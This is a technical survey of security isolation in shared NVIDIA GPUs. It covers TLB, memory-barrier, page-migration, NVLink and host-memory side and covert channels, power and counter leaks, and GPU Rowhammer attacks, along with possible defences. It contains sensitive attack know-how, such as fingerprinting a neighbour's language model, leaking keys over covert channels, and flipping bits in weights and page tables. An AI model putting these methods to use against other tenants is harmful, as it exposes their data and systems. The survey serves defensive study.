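### Clearing the hardware between turns

With time-sliced vGPUs, programs from different virtual machines never run at the same time, but one machine's entries remain in the TLB when the next machine takes its turn. Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, exploited this on NVIDIA's A10, a common choice for vGPU cloud services. Their attacker fills the last-level TLB before the victim's turn and checks afterwards which entries are gone. A turn lasts milliseconds, long enough for a graphics program to use much of the TLB. Almost every part shows some use, so the attacker has to measure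 how heavily the victim used each one.

The researchers identified, with up to 91% accuracy, the websites that a virtual-desktop user visited. They also detected hidden opponents in the video game Counter-Strike 2. Address randomisation doesn't work under vGPU, so a program leaves a similar pattern each time, which helped the researchers. NVIDIA decided that the issue was not a bug, but told them that its newer GPU designs would isolate TLBs better.

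Flushing the TLBs and caches at every switch would remove the traces. The next program would then have to reload its data. The H100 has 50 MB of L2 cache. If its memory supplies 2 TB per second, refilling the cache takes

50 MB ÷ 2,000 GB/s = 25 microseconds,

or a little over 1% of a two-millisecond turn.

TLBs probably take longer to refill. A virtual machine with 12 GB of GPU memory in 2 MB pages has about 6,000 pages. On the GPUs that Zhang and colleagues measured, an access that missed every TLB took at least 400 cycles longer than one that hit. At 1.5 GHz, 6,000 misses in a row would add 1.6 milliseconds. If 16 hardware units handled them in parallel, as in the design that *Dead on Arrival* describes, the delay would fall to 0.1 milliseconds, or 5% of the turn. These rough estimates are probably high, since a program rarely uses all its data in one turn. Longer turns would reduce the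 slowdown but make the other tenants wait longer.

NVIDIA's hardware can already flush the L2 cache. Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) found in *Behind Bars* that ending a GPU process on an H100 empties the whole cache, including the parts that belong to other MIG instances. This is harmless under time slicing, where only one tenant runs at a time. Under MIG, however, a tenant who repeatedly starts and ends processes could probably slow down all the others.

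Flushing does not stop TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, because that attack measures the length of turns. To hide the length, every turn would have to last equally long, whether or not the tenant has work to do. vGPU's fixed-share policy comes close to this. It gives each vGPU a constant share of computing time, based on the maximum number of vGPUs the GPU can hold. If the GPU can hold four and only one is running, three quarters of its computing time goes unused. This is presumably why vGPU defaults to a best-effort policy, in which virtual machines compete for time.

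### Dividing the hardware

If each tenant has its own SMs and its own part of the L2 cache, one tenant's loads cannot push another's data out of the cache. Gu and colleagues tested whether MIG achieves this on an H100. They ran loads, stores, GPU kernel launches and memory-management calls in one MIG instance, while a program in another checked whether it had lost any data from its part of the L2 cache. Across 1,000 repetitions, the program lost data only through the cache flush at the end of a process.

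The main drawback of this separation is idle hardware. An A100 has 108 SMs, but MIG's seven slices have 14 SMs each, so ten SMs stay unused. Instances also come in only a few sizes. On the 40 GB model, a tenant who needs 11 GB has to take a 20 GB instance, because the next size down has 10 GB. The other 9 GB sits idle, and no other tenant can use it.

GPUGuard, a research design from 2019, avoids some of this waste by separating programs only when it detects signs of an attack. It monitors the GPU's performance counters for unusual contention and, when it finds some, partitions the hardware between the programs involved. But an attacker may get some data out before GPUGuard reacts, and a false alarm slows down innocent programs.

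Zhang and colleagues considered GPUGuard unnecessary now that MIG separates tenants more strongly. The gaps in MIG, including the one they found, weaken that argument, but GPUGuard in its current form would not close them. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that MIG also divides the performance counters, so a monitor in one instance would probably miss an attacker in another. They suggest monitoring all instances from the host.

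All tenants share a randomised cache, but it hides which addresses compete for the same space. In a normal cache or TLB, a fixed function of the address selects the set, a small group of slots where an entry can go. Zhang and colleagues recovered these functions for NVIDIA's TLBs, which were simple combinations of address bits. If the function also used a secret key, an attacker could no longer calculate which pages compete.

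The attacker could still find such pages by trial and error, so the GPU would have to change the key regularly and move or reload the cached data after each change. Randomisation also doesn't hide how much of the cache a neighbour uses in total. Most research on randomised caches concerns CPUs, so it is uncertain how much they would slow a GPU.

MIG does not partition the GPU's connection to the host, and *Veiled Pathways* (2024) describes covert and side channels that use that connection's bandwidth to bypass MIG. The gaps in memory isolation are more surprising, because NVIDIA promised to isolate the GPU's memory system but does not promise to isolate the host connection.

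### The last-level TLB

NVIDIA promises in its documentation that each MIG instance has its own path through the entire memory system. None of the examples it gives involves the TLBs, so Zhang and colleagues examined those.

Researchers worked out how the TLBs were organised by changing a page-table entry in GPU memory and checking whether the GPU still used the old translation, which meant a TLB held a copy. On the A30 and A100, each pair of SMs has small TLBs, each cluster has a larger one, and the whole GPU has a last-level TLB in two halves. With MIG on, every instance still had access to the full last-level TLB.

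Ordinary programs hardly ever use it. A cluster's TLB has 2,048 entries, and each entry covers 16 pages of up to 2 MB:

2,048 × 16 × 2 MB = 64 GB.

That exceeds the memory of any MIG instance on these GPUs. An attacker can still reach the last-level TLB by choosing pages that compete for the same few entries in the cluster's TLB. In the team's covert channel, the sender overloads one half of the last-level TLB to signal a zero and the other half to signal a one. The receiver identifies the overloaded half because its own accesses through that half slow from under 850 cycles to over 1,250.

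The channel carried 31,470 bits per second on an A30, with 0.21% errors. A slower version, at about 18,000 bits per second, had no errors. The team then placed three of its own accounts on one A100 at Puzl Cloud, a commercial service, and reached almost the same top speed. Training a neural network on the third account, which was not part of the channel, made no difference. When the sender's own instance also trained one, the speed fell to 25,420 bits per second, mainly because the sender had to take turns with the training program.

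The TLB also leaked information without a cooperating sender. From one instance, the team could tell with 100% accuracy which of six machine-learning frameworks had started in another. Framework names are not very sensitive, and the attack works only during start-up, while the victim loads its model and data.

NVIDIA would have to change its hardware to divide the last-level TLB. A monitor built for existing GPUs runs in an otherwise empty MIG instance. When it detects heavy use of the last-level TLB, it repeatedly flushes the part the channel depends on, masking the signal. A neighbour's training run took about 79 minutes with or without the monitor. However, the operator cannot rent out the monitor's instance, which on an A100 can mean losing one instance in seven. Constant monitoring also uses power.

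According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA says it has dealt with the TLB side channel on Hopper. Wang and Oswald list the H100, a Hopper GPU, among those in which Zhang and colleagues found the flaw, but Zhang and colleagues tested only the older Turing and Ampere generations.

### Memory barriers

A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a program's earlier memory operations finish before its later ones begin. Gu and colleagues found that barriers issued in one MIG instance have effects in others. They ran a program that did nothing but count in one instance and measured its L2 activity with NVIDIA's profiling tool. The tool normally recorded fewer than 1,000 barriers, but it recorded up to 194,000 when a program in another instance issued barriers continuously.

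Operators often block access to the profiler, but a tenant can also detect barriers by timing loads. When a neighbour repeatedly launches GPU kernels, loads take less than 1% longer on average. Ordinary loads vary too much for an attacker to notice this reliably, but a special type of load, which seems to follow stricter ordering rules, has timing steady enough to show the difference. On Hopper GPUs, launching a kernel triggers barriers automatically, so an attacker can observe the rhythm of a neighbour's launches.

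Language models launch GPU kernels in recognisable rhythms. On an H100, the attacker identified with 94% accuracy which of 20 models a neighbour was running. The attacker could also measure the length of an answer, because a model processes the whole prompt at once but generates the answer token by token, launching many short kernels in quick succession. Timing these kernels revealed the exact number of tokens with 97.4% accuracy for GPT-Neo 1.3B answers of 30 to 100 tokens.

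These measurements assume that the model handles one request at a time. If it handles several together, the attacker can observe a set of answer lengths but cannot match them to requests. Gu and colleagues argue that MIG customers mostly run small services with one request at a time, which is plausible but depends on the customer. Other tenants also add noise. With two more programs launching GPU kernels 3,000 times per second, the capacity of the team's covert channel fell from 1,570 to 770 bits per second.

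On the older A30 and A100, kernel launches do not trigger barriers, so these attacks on language models fail. Some memory-management calls still trigger barriers, so programs that frequently make such calls remain exposed.

A tenant can hide its kernel launches by renting another instance and issuing random barriers from it, but must then pay for both. It could instead add barriers to its own program, which would slow the program's memory accesses far more than a neighbour's. Merging many short GPU kernels into a few long ones gives an attacker less to observe but takes a lot of programming work, especially for software that relies on NVIDIA's closed libraries.

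NVIDIA told the team that stronger isolation in its Blackwell GPUs makes the signal harder to separate from noise. It gave them no details of a fix for Hopper.

### Page migration on the GH200

In the GH200, a 900 GB/s link connects the 72-core CPU to the GPU. The GPU can read main memory directly over this link, but its own memory is faster. Hardware counters therefore track how often the GPU accesses each region of main memory. When a counter reaches 256, the GPU notifies the driver, which moves the region's most recently accessed page to GPU memory.

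In PAGE404, Nazaraliyev and colleagues showed that this mechanism leaks information between MIG instances. The GPU has only 256 counters, in eight sets of 32. Each covers 2 MB of main memory, so together they track 512 MB at a time. When a set is full, a newly used region takes over the counter of an older region, whose count starts again from zero. The team found that one tenant could take over another's counters just as easily with MIG as without it.

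To use this as a covert channel, the receiver accesses a page almost 256 times and pauses. The sender either takes over the receiver's counter, to signal a one, or does nothing, to signal a zero. The receiver then makes the last few accesses. If the page moves to GPU memory, the counter was intact and the bit is a zero.

All tenants on a GH200 share the driver module, which provides another channel. The driver handles page moves in the same queue as page faults, and it may have to wait for locks that other memory operations hold. An attacker can infer what a neighbour is doing from how long the driver takes to move a page. On an idle machine, the attacker can make about 20 to 30 more accesses before the page moves, and a busy neighbour increases that number.

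### What the channels can carry

The counter channel's 8,500 bits per second and 1.5% errors are for a single set of counters. With these figures, the capacity formula, *C* = *R* × (1 − *H*(*p*)), gives

*H*(0.015) = −0.015 log₂ 0.015 − 0.985 log₂ 0.985 ≈ 0.112

*C* = 8,500 × (1 − 0.112) ≈ 7,500 bits per second.

At 7,500 bits per second, sending a 128-bit encryption key takes about 17 milliseconds. A language model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters has 140 GB of weights, or 1.12 trillion bits. Sending them would take nearly five years.

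The table shows the same calculation for the other channels between MIG instances. The result for memory barriers uses the highest capacity that Gu and colleagues measured.

| Channel | GPU | Raw speed and errors | Capacity | 128-bit key | 140 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-level TLB | A30 | 31,470 bits/s, 0.21% | 30,800 bits/s | 4 ms | 14 months |
| Memory barriers | H100 | Several speeds tested | 1,570 bits/s | 82 ms | 23 years |
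| Migration counters, one set | GH200 | 8,500 bits/s, 1.5% | 7,500 bits/s | 17 ms | 4.7 years |
| Migration counters, two sets | GH200 | 15,500 bits/s, about 5% | 11,100 bits/s | 12 ms | 3.2 years |
| Driver delays | GH200 | 8,100 bits/s, 4% | 6,100 bits/s | 21 ms | 5.8 years |

The capacities are somewhat optimistic because the formula assumes that every error flips a bit. These channels can also lose or duplicate bits, and those errors are harder to correct. The channel through driver delays delivered the message in only about half of its runs.

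These channels are all too slow to be a practical way to steal a large model, but fast enough to leak keys and passwords. They are a threat only if someone has planted a sender, for instance in a software library that the victim uses. A tenant who can rule this out has more reason to worry about side channels than about these channels.

### What a neighbour can learn on the GH200

The counters are of limited use for spying on ordinary programs, because a program that keeps all its data in GPU memory does not use them. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reached 94% accuracy with ten GPU programs, but they had modified those programs to keep their data in main memory.

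Driver delays reveal more because every GPU program calls the driver. The team used these delays to identify which of 20 small language models, with at most about three billion parameters, a neighbour was running. Accuracy reached 94%. When the team trained a classifier on recordings from one cloud service and tested it on another with a different driver version, accuracy fell to 72%, compared with 5% for guessing. An attacker could therefore train a classifier on a machine rented from a different cloud service than the victim's, though the results would be less reliable.

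The delays even revealed programs that did not use the GPU, because heavy memory management on the CPU can also hold up the driver. The team told 25 CPU benchmark programs apart with up to 89% accuracy.

Using Google's Gemma 3 1B, the team estimated the length of a request from the time between the start of the process and the characteristic pattern at its end. Their estimates of the combined length of the prompt and answer were off by an average of 4.6 tokens. The 20 test prompts had only 8 to 18 tokens, while the answers had 9 to 128, so the attack mainly measured the length of the answer. The model handled only one request at a time. Recordings of the same prompts were apparently in both the training and the test data, so the error could well be larger for new prompts.

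More precise attacks may be possible. A counter keeps its value when a process ends and resets only when a new process starts on an idle GPU. If an attacker's page lies in the same 2 MB region as the victim's, the attacker could use the counter they share to estimate how often the victim accessed its page. Nazaraliyev and colleagues put the margin of error at 5%.

### NVIDIA's reply and possible fixes

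NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said it does not consider them a security issue. It described the leak as coarse-grained and said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, which connects the GH200's CPU and GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that PAGE404 does not require the attacker and victim to share a physical NVLink connection. They argue that tenants on a machine with several GH200s could still delay each other through the driver.

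The researchers are more convincing about NVLink, because the driver delays arise in software. "Coarse-grained" is a fair description of the side channels so far, which have revealed a model's identity and the approximate length of a request but none of its text. Coarseness is a weaker reason to discount the covert channel, which can transmit a key in a fraction of a second. A company may also consider its choice of model confidential, and MIG is supposed to keep other tenants from learning it.

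Dividing the counters among the instances would close the counter channel. With seven instances, each could have one of the eight sets but could then track only 64 MB of main memory at a time. Programs that use more main memory would probably run more slowly, because the GPU would lose its counts for some frequently used pages. An operator could also avoid the leak by turning off counter-based migration, but then frequently used pages would stay in slower main memory unless programs moved them.

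The driver channel is harder to close. vGPU's separate guest drivers are not an option on the GH200. Even on other machines, these drivers all depend on one host manager, where Nazaraliyev and colleagues warn that similar delays might appear.

Another 2026 attack, Migraine, suggests that separate drivers are not enough. The attack, by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, uses competition between page faults to obtain information from another MIG instance. Nazaraliyev and colleagues report that it works even when the instances belong to separate vGPUs. For now, tenants who need to hide which model they run should rent a whole GPU and use their own driver.

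## Limiting leaks between GPUs and through performance and power readings

A tenant who rents a whole GPU does not share its SMs, caches or TLBs with other tenants, but does share the rest of the server. NVIDIA's NVLink connections let GPUs in the same server read each other's memory, and the GPUs also share the server's main memory. The driver reports readings, such as traffic counts and power draw, that can reflect other tenants' workloads.

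### Attacks over NVLink

In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) attacked one GPU from another on NVIDIA's DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs. They found that data goes into the L2 cache of the GPU whose memory holds it, even when a program on another GPU requests it. An attacker can therefore allocate memory on the victim's GPU and use Prime+Probe on its L2 cache over NVLink, without running any code there. Loads took about 630 clock cycles if the attacker's data was still in the cache and 950 if the victim had pushed it out.

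The team used these timings to tell six GPU programs apart with 99.91% accuracy on an otherwise quiet machine. They also built a covert channel and reported a speed of 3.95 megabytes per second, which seems too fast. The channel sent one bit at a time through each of four parts of the cache, and each bit took at least 630 cycles. At the P100's clock speed of about 1.5 GHz, this allows at most 1.2 megabytes per second, so the unit may really be megabits. Even at 3.95 megabits per second, 140 GB of model weights would take less than four days to send, compared with 14 months over the fastest channel between MIG instances.

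NVLink also leaks information about the programs using it. In *Beyond the Bridge*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024) repeatedly copied 256 bytes between two V100 GPUs and timed each copy. A copy took about 28,000 cycles when the link was idle and 68,000 when another program was using it. Four scientific programs produced visibly different patterns, but the team did not measure how often an attacker could identify a program from its pattern.

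In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) measured this with 18 programs. They rated their classifiers by F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications and is close to accuracy here. With timing alone, the score was 97% on two V100s in Google's cloud and 83% on two P100s in a DGX-1. On the V100s, it fell to 73% when the victim used eight GPUs. The attacker could also tell which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was rendering, with a score of 87%.

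These timing attacks work only if the attacker and victim share a virtual machine or a server without virtual machines, because otherwise the attacker cannot send traffic over the victim's link. But NVIDIA's GPUs also count the bytes that cross each link, and these counts include other programs' traffic. *NVBleed* describes a test with two virtual machines, each with two GPUs. A counter in the attacker's virtual machine tracked the victim's traffic, even though nothing was crossing the link between the two machines. The attacker could use its readings to identify the characters with a score of 89%.

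The attacker needs a driver that allows access to the counters. Tenants can often install such a driver in their own virtual machines. However, the researchers created both virtual machines inside a single rented one, so the test doesn't show that Google links different customers' GPUs in this way.

### Attacks through main memory

GPUs can affect each other even without a link. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran an attacker on one GPU that timed reads from its own buffer in main memory. These reads slowed when a victim on another GPU wrote to main memory through the same memory controller.

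The delay depended mainly on how many different pages the victim wrote to. At 4 GB per second, writes spread over a large region delayed the attacker's reads by 80 nanoseconds, while writes that reused a small region did not delay them. The likely cause is the IOMMU, which must look up translations in main memory when its TLB doesn't hold them. The delay disappeared when the team turned off the IOMMU and returned when they turned it back on. Operators need the IOMMU to confine the GPU, so turning it off is not a sensible defence.

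Some servers keep part of a language model in main memory because it doesn't fit on the GPU. Such a model can keep writing to main memory while it generates an answer, so an attacker can estimate the answer's length from how long the slowdown lasts. When the researchers fixed the answer lengths, the attacker's estimates ranked them almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. When the model generated answers without a fixed length, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

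The 0.99 figure is also based only on the runs in which the attacker could separate one request from the next, which were six of nine for the larger models. The attack needed requests to come one at a time, at least a couple of seconds apart. It also needed main memory to be busy, although the attacker could generate that load.

The attack sometimes revealed that a model had refused a request, because refusals tend to be short. It detected refusals by a small Qwen model with 95.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It was unreliable on a Llama model and failed on a Mistral model that rarely refused. It detected nothing from vLLM with LMCache, a production system that writes to main memory in short bursts.

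Song and colleagues showed that the channel works across processes, containers and user accounts. Virtual machines would probably not stop it either, because they don't change which memory controller a GPU uses.

| Channel | GPUs | Covert channel | What a spy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote L2 cache | P100, DGX-1 | 3.95 MB/s as reported, 1.3% errors | Six programs, 99.91% accuracy |
| NVLink timing, 2024 | Two V100s | 45,500 bits/s, 3.2% errors | Not measured |
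| NVLink timing, 2025 | P100, DGX-1 | 60,710 bits/s, 1.9% errors | 18 programs, F1 score 83% |
| NVLink timing, 2025 | V100, Google's cloud | 70,590 bits/s, 4.8% errors | 18 programs, F1 score 97% |
| NVLink counters | V100, Google's cloud | 1,880 bits/s, 7.5% errors | 50 characters across virtual machines, F1 score 89% |
| Main memory | RTX Ada and Blackwell cards | 20 bits/s, 0–2% errors | Answer length, correlation up to 0.99 |

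The main-memory channel needs more than six seconds to send a 128-bit key, which is still fast enough to be useful to an attacker.

### Performance counters

GPUs count events such as memory accesses to help programmers find what slows their programs down. On a shared GPU, these counts can reveal another tenant's activity. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) showed that a spy program could work out the internal parameters of a neural network that another program was running, including the number of neurons in a layer (UC Riverside, 2018). Changes in the amount of free memory also show when another tenant allocates memory and how much.

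NIST's *CVE-2018-6260 Detail* (2018) records the counter leak and notes that an attacker needs a local user account. The flaw's severity score was only 2.2 out of 10. Naked Security reported that users had to change settings by hand as well as update the driver. NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* explains that drivers since versions 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows usually let only administrators read the counters.

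This inconveniences performance engineers, whose profiling tools stop with an error until an administrator grants access. For work in a container, the administrator has to grant it on the host or when starting the container. The older Linux setting allowed either all users or only privileged users to access the counters.

Since driver version R610, administrators can grant profiling access to individual users or groups. One permission covers only a program's own activity, while others cover the whole GPU. On a shared GPU, an operator should normally grant only the narrower permission, which lets engineers profile their own code. The permissions apply to every GPU a user can access, so an operator cannot allow a user full profiling on one GPU and forbid it on another.

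Blocking access to the counters doesn't stop timing attacks. Without them, the attacker in *NVBleed* estimated the traffic from copy times and still identified the characters with a score of 83%. Ordinary programs can also still check how much memory is free, but MIG and vGPU largely prevent this leak by giving each tenant a fixed amount of memory.

### Power and temperature

A GPU uses more power when it has more work to do, and NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool normally shows power and temperature to any user. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) recorded both readings about seven times per second for two minutes while an A40 ran language or vision models. A classifier identified a language model's family with 95% accuracy and a vision model's family with 91%. It also determined features of the model's design, such as the number of layers.

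The team let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording. An attacker could not arrange this, although the team argues that it is unnecessary when a model runs continuously. They also present the method as an attack between MIG instances, but the A40 does not support MIG.

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that MIG does not hide power draw. A container with only a small MIG instance of an A100 could read the whole GPU's power draw without administrator rights.

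They also used the A100's power readings to estimate users' ages. The language model they tested compresses earlier conversation into an internal state, and this state affects which parts of the model process later text and therefore how long the model runs. Power drops when the model finishes, so the readings show the running time. The attacker sent the same harmless text to the victim's session and to known sessions, then compared the running times. The age estimates were off by 9.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age.

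That is a small improvement for a lot of effort. The attack took more than five minutes of measurements per person, and the service had to let the attacker add text to the victim's session. The users were also synthetic. More importantly, the attack showed that power readings can reveal something about what a user wrote, whereas *Energon* only revealed which model was running.

NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that operators should turn off these readings for sensitive uses such as MIG and confidential computing. Fu and colleagues note that Linux similarly restricted access to CPU power readings after researchers used them to recover encryption keys.

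Honest users need power and temperature readings to measure energy use and check whether heat is slowing their GPU down. An operator could record the readings on the host and give each tenant an average for a completed job. But on a GPU with several tenants, even this average would include the neighbours' power use.

### Clock frequency and electromagnetic emission

When a GPU reaches its power or temperature limit, it lowers its clock frequency. Power use depends partly on the data a program processes, so the data can also affect how fast the program runs. *Hot Pixels* (2023) covers such attacks on GPUs and Arm chips. Hiding the power readings is not enough, because an attacker who can time a computation doesn't need to read a sensor. An operator can instead fix the clock at a frequency low enough that the GPU never reaches its limits, but programs then run more slowly than they otherwise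 could.

Electromagnetic attacks require an antenna or probe near the GPU, and detailed power measurements require instruments attached to the hardware. Dutta and colleagues cite earlier attacks of both kinds on GPUs, most of which aimed to recover encryption keys. Another cloud tenant cannot normally carry out such attacks, but someone with access to the data centre could.

Measuring instruments also provide far more detail than a GPU's own power sensor. Fu and colleagues read the A100's sensor 50 times per second, but sampled the power of a separate programmable chip 40 million times per second. Although the chip performed the same operations in the same order for every user, its power draw revealed which of four private facts applied to each person in 49 of 64 cases, compared with about 16 by guessing. Constant-time code therefore does not protect against someone who can measure power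 directly. Locked server rooms and shielding help without slowing programs down.

### Slower sensors and coarser timers

An operator who cannot block access to a reading can update it less often. *Rendered Insecure* suggested limiting how often programs can read the counters or how precise the results are. But in *NVBleed*, an attacker who could read the NVLink counters only once per second still identified the characters with a score above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. With less frequent updates, performance engineers would also lose much of the detail they need to find short delays.

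An attacker can also repeat a computation to make up for a slow sensor. In a preliminary test by Fu and colleagues, repetition stretched the differences in running time to about a second on average, long enough for a sensor that updates only a few times per second to detect.

Coarser timers have similar limits. The copies in *Beyond the Bridge* took about 40,000 cycles longer when the link was busy. On a CPU running at 2 to 3 GHz, that is 13 to 20 microseconds, so a timer with one-microsecond resolution would still detect it. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, an L2 miss took only 320 cycles longer than a hit, or about 0.2 microseconds on the P100. That timer would hide a single miss, but an attacker could time many loads together or build a timer from a program that counts continuously. Programmers also need precise timers to measure how fast their code runs.

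### Limiting and padding traffic

Limiting each tenant's bandwidth would not stop the NVLink channels. The receiver in *NVBleed* copied 256 bytes per bit. At 70,590 bits per second, this uses

70,590 × 256 bytes ≈ 18 MB per second,

which is less than 0.1% of the capacity of a single 25 GB/s link. An operator would have to limit the number of copies instead, which would slow honest programs that exchange many small messages. Monitoring for a constant stream of tiny copies would affect them less, though some could still trigger false alarms.

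Song and colleagues tested padding on the main-memory channel by making a victim always use the same amount of memory. With a constant 256 MiB, the attacker's accuracy fell from 96% to 47%, no better than guessing, but with 64 MiB it was still 70%. The victim has to keep writing to the extra memory, which uses bandwidth that other programs may need. The team did not measure how much this would slow a real service.

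Reserving bandwidth prevents a neighbour's traffic from affecting a tenant's transfers. If two tenants each have half of a link, neither can tell from its own speed whether the other half is busy. But neither can use the other's half when it is idle, so a large transfer may take twice as long as it would with the whole link. The reservation also has to cover everything the traffic passes through, including the connections inside each GPU. According to *NVBleed*, NVLink hardware does not support the kind of dynamic partitioning that GPUGuard uses.

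### Separate memory controllers and whole servers

An operator can close the main-memory channel by placing tenants on different memory controllers. On a two-socket server, a victim using the same controller as the attacker added 336 nanoseconds to reads that normally took 845, while a victim using the other socket's controller added 0.3 nanoseconds. Neither tenant needs to change its software, but each has to keep its data in the memory attached to its own socket. A server with only two separate groups of controllers can keep only two tenants apart this way.

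An operator can close the NVLink channels by giving all linked GPUs to one tenant. In newer servers, switches connect the GPUs, and software on the host can divide them into separate groups. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes this on a B300 server with eight GPUs, which the operator can assign in groups of one, two, four or eight, so a tenant who needs three has to take four.

This grouping should stop attacks on a remote L2 cache, because GPUs in different groups cannot use NVLink to reach each other's memory. Groups on the same switch might still be able to slow each other down, since *NVBleed* did not test switches. Encrypting the links would hide the data but not the amount or timing of the traffic.

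Renting the whole server keeps other tenants off its links, main memory and sensors. It is also the most wasteful option for small jobs, since a tenant who needs two of eight GPUs also pays for six idle ones.

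## Protecting GPU memory against Rowhammer

Even a tenant who rents a whole server relies on its memory to store data without corrupting it. A Rowhammer attack flips bits in memory the attacker isn't allowed to write to, by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighboring rows of memory cells. Page tables don't prevent this, because the attacker accesses only their own memory. The attack can also target the page tables, which are stored in the same physical memory.

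### How accessing one row changes another

GPU memory is DRAM, which holds each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows of one or two kilobytes, and thousands of rows form a bank. To read from a row, the memory chip first has to activate it, which copies the whole row into a buffer. Each activation drains a little charge from the neighbouring rows. Cells also lose charge on their own, so the memory refreshes every row at regular intervals. An attacker who activates a row often enough between two refreshes can flip a bit in a neighbouring row.

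Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. It refreshes each row about every 22 milliseconds, and a bank typically needs about 45 nanoseconds between activations. Between two refreshes of a row, an attacker therefore has time for at most

22 ms ÷ 45 ns ≈ 490,000 activations.

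The weakest cells the team found flipped after about 12,300 activations of one nearby row.

Refreshing memory more often is not a practical defense on its own. Keeping an attacker below 12,300 activations would require refreshing every row every 0.55 milliseconds, 40 times as often as now, which would probably leave no time for programs to use the memory.

### Refreshing threatened rows

Target row refresh (TRR) gives extra refreshes only to rows at risk from Rowhammer. The memory chip keeps a short list of rows that programs activate often and refreshes the rows next to them early. It does this during the time already set aside for normal refreshes, so programs do not slow down.

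An attacker can fill the list of tracked rows with decoys because the list is short. GPUHammer found no bit flips on the A6000 when hammering up to 16 rows of a bank at once, but found flips with 17 or more, so the chip can probably track only 16 rows per bank.

Decoys also use up activations. In GPUHammer, each decoy received as many activations as the row next to the victim, about 16,000 between refreshes. This is barely above the 12,300 that the weakest cells tolerate, and the team found only eight bit flips in four banks.

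*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), later work by the same group, removed this limit. The team found that TRR on these chips acts only about once every 72 refresh commands. These commands come up to 1.9 microseconds apart, so TRR can leave gaps of about 137 microseconds, long enough for some 3,000 activations. The team timed its accesses to fit this schedule, which let it activate the row next to the victim far more often than the decoys. CyberInsider (2026) reports about 110,000 activations between refreshes with the new method, nearly nine times what the weakest cells tolerate.

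### Correcting flipped bits

Error-correcting codes (ECC) repair bit flips after they happen. The usual kind, SECDED, corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, for a 72-bit word.

The positions in the word are numbered from 0 to 71. Positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hold seven of the check bits. The memory controller sets them so that the position numbers of all the ones in the word, combined with ⊕, give 0. Position 0 holds the eighth check bit, which makes the total number of ones even. The data fills the other 64 positions.

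When the controller reads the word, it repeats both calculations. If bits have flipped, the first calculation gives the combination of their position numbers, called the syndrome.

- **One flip, at position 13.** The syndrome is 13 and the number of ones is odd. The controller flips bit 13 back, and the word is correct again.
- **Two flips, at positions 13 and 22.** The syndrome is 13 ⊕ 22 = 27 and the number of ones is even. An even number with a syndrome other than 0 means at least two flips. The controller can't tell which bits they are, because flips at 1 and 26 would also give 27, so it reports an uncorrectable error.
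- **Three flips, at positions 13, 22 and 38.** The syndrome is 13 ⊕ 22 ⊕ 38 = 61 and the number of ones is odd, exactly as if only bit 61 had flipped. The controller flips bit 61 and reports a corrected error, but the word now has four wrong bits.

The code catches some triple flips. If the third flip were at position 70 instead of 38, the syndrome would be 93. The codeword has no position 93, so the controller would report an uncorrectable error.

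NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code its GPUs use. GPUThor assumes, based partly on its own tests, that workstation cards have 8 check bits for every 128 data bits. That halves the storage for check bits from 12.5% of the data to 6.25%, but full SECDED needs nine check bits for 128 data bits, eight to locate a single flipped bit and a ninth to show whether the number of ones is odd or even. If the assumption is right, some double flips must look like single flips, and the GPU would silently "correct" the wrong bit.

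GPUHammer found that enabling ECC on the A6000 slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. GDDR cards ship with ECC off, and GPUBreach found that two cloud providers left it off by default on A6000 and A4000 machines.

### From wrong answers to control of the host

GPUHammer used Rowhammer bit flips to damage image classifiers that stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which have one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655.

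One such flip reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80% to 0.08%. Across five models, average accuracy fell from 71% to 0.08%. The team made 50 attempts per model, each with the flip in a different weight, and reported the worst result, but eight were usually enough. Two other flips landed in fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The attack relied on a memory manager that immediately gives one program's freed memory to the next, which let the attacker place the victim's weights on a weak cell.

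NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to turn on ECC (The Hacker News, 2025). This was good advice at the time, because ECC corrects single-bit flips and GPUHammer produced only those.

Three attacks published in 2026 targeted page tables instead of model weights. With 4 KB pages, flipping the tenth-lowest bit of an entry's page number moves the entry's target by 2⁹ × 4 KB = 2 MB. If the new target is a page table, the attacker can edit that table to reach any memory they choose.

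GDDRHammer hammered the rows on both sides of the victim row and produced 758 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. GeForge produced only 18 on the same model, but it also worked on the RTX 3060, a consumer card. Wan reports in *GeForge* that a single flip was enough for the attack to read and write all of the GPU's memory. Both attacks could take over the host only if the IOMMU was off, as it commonly is on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

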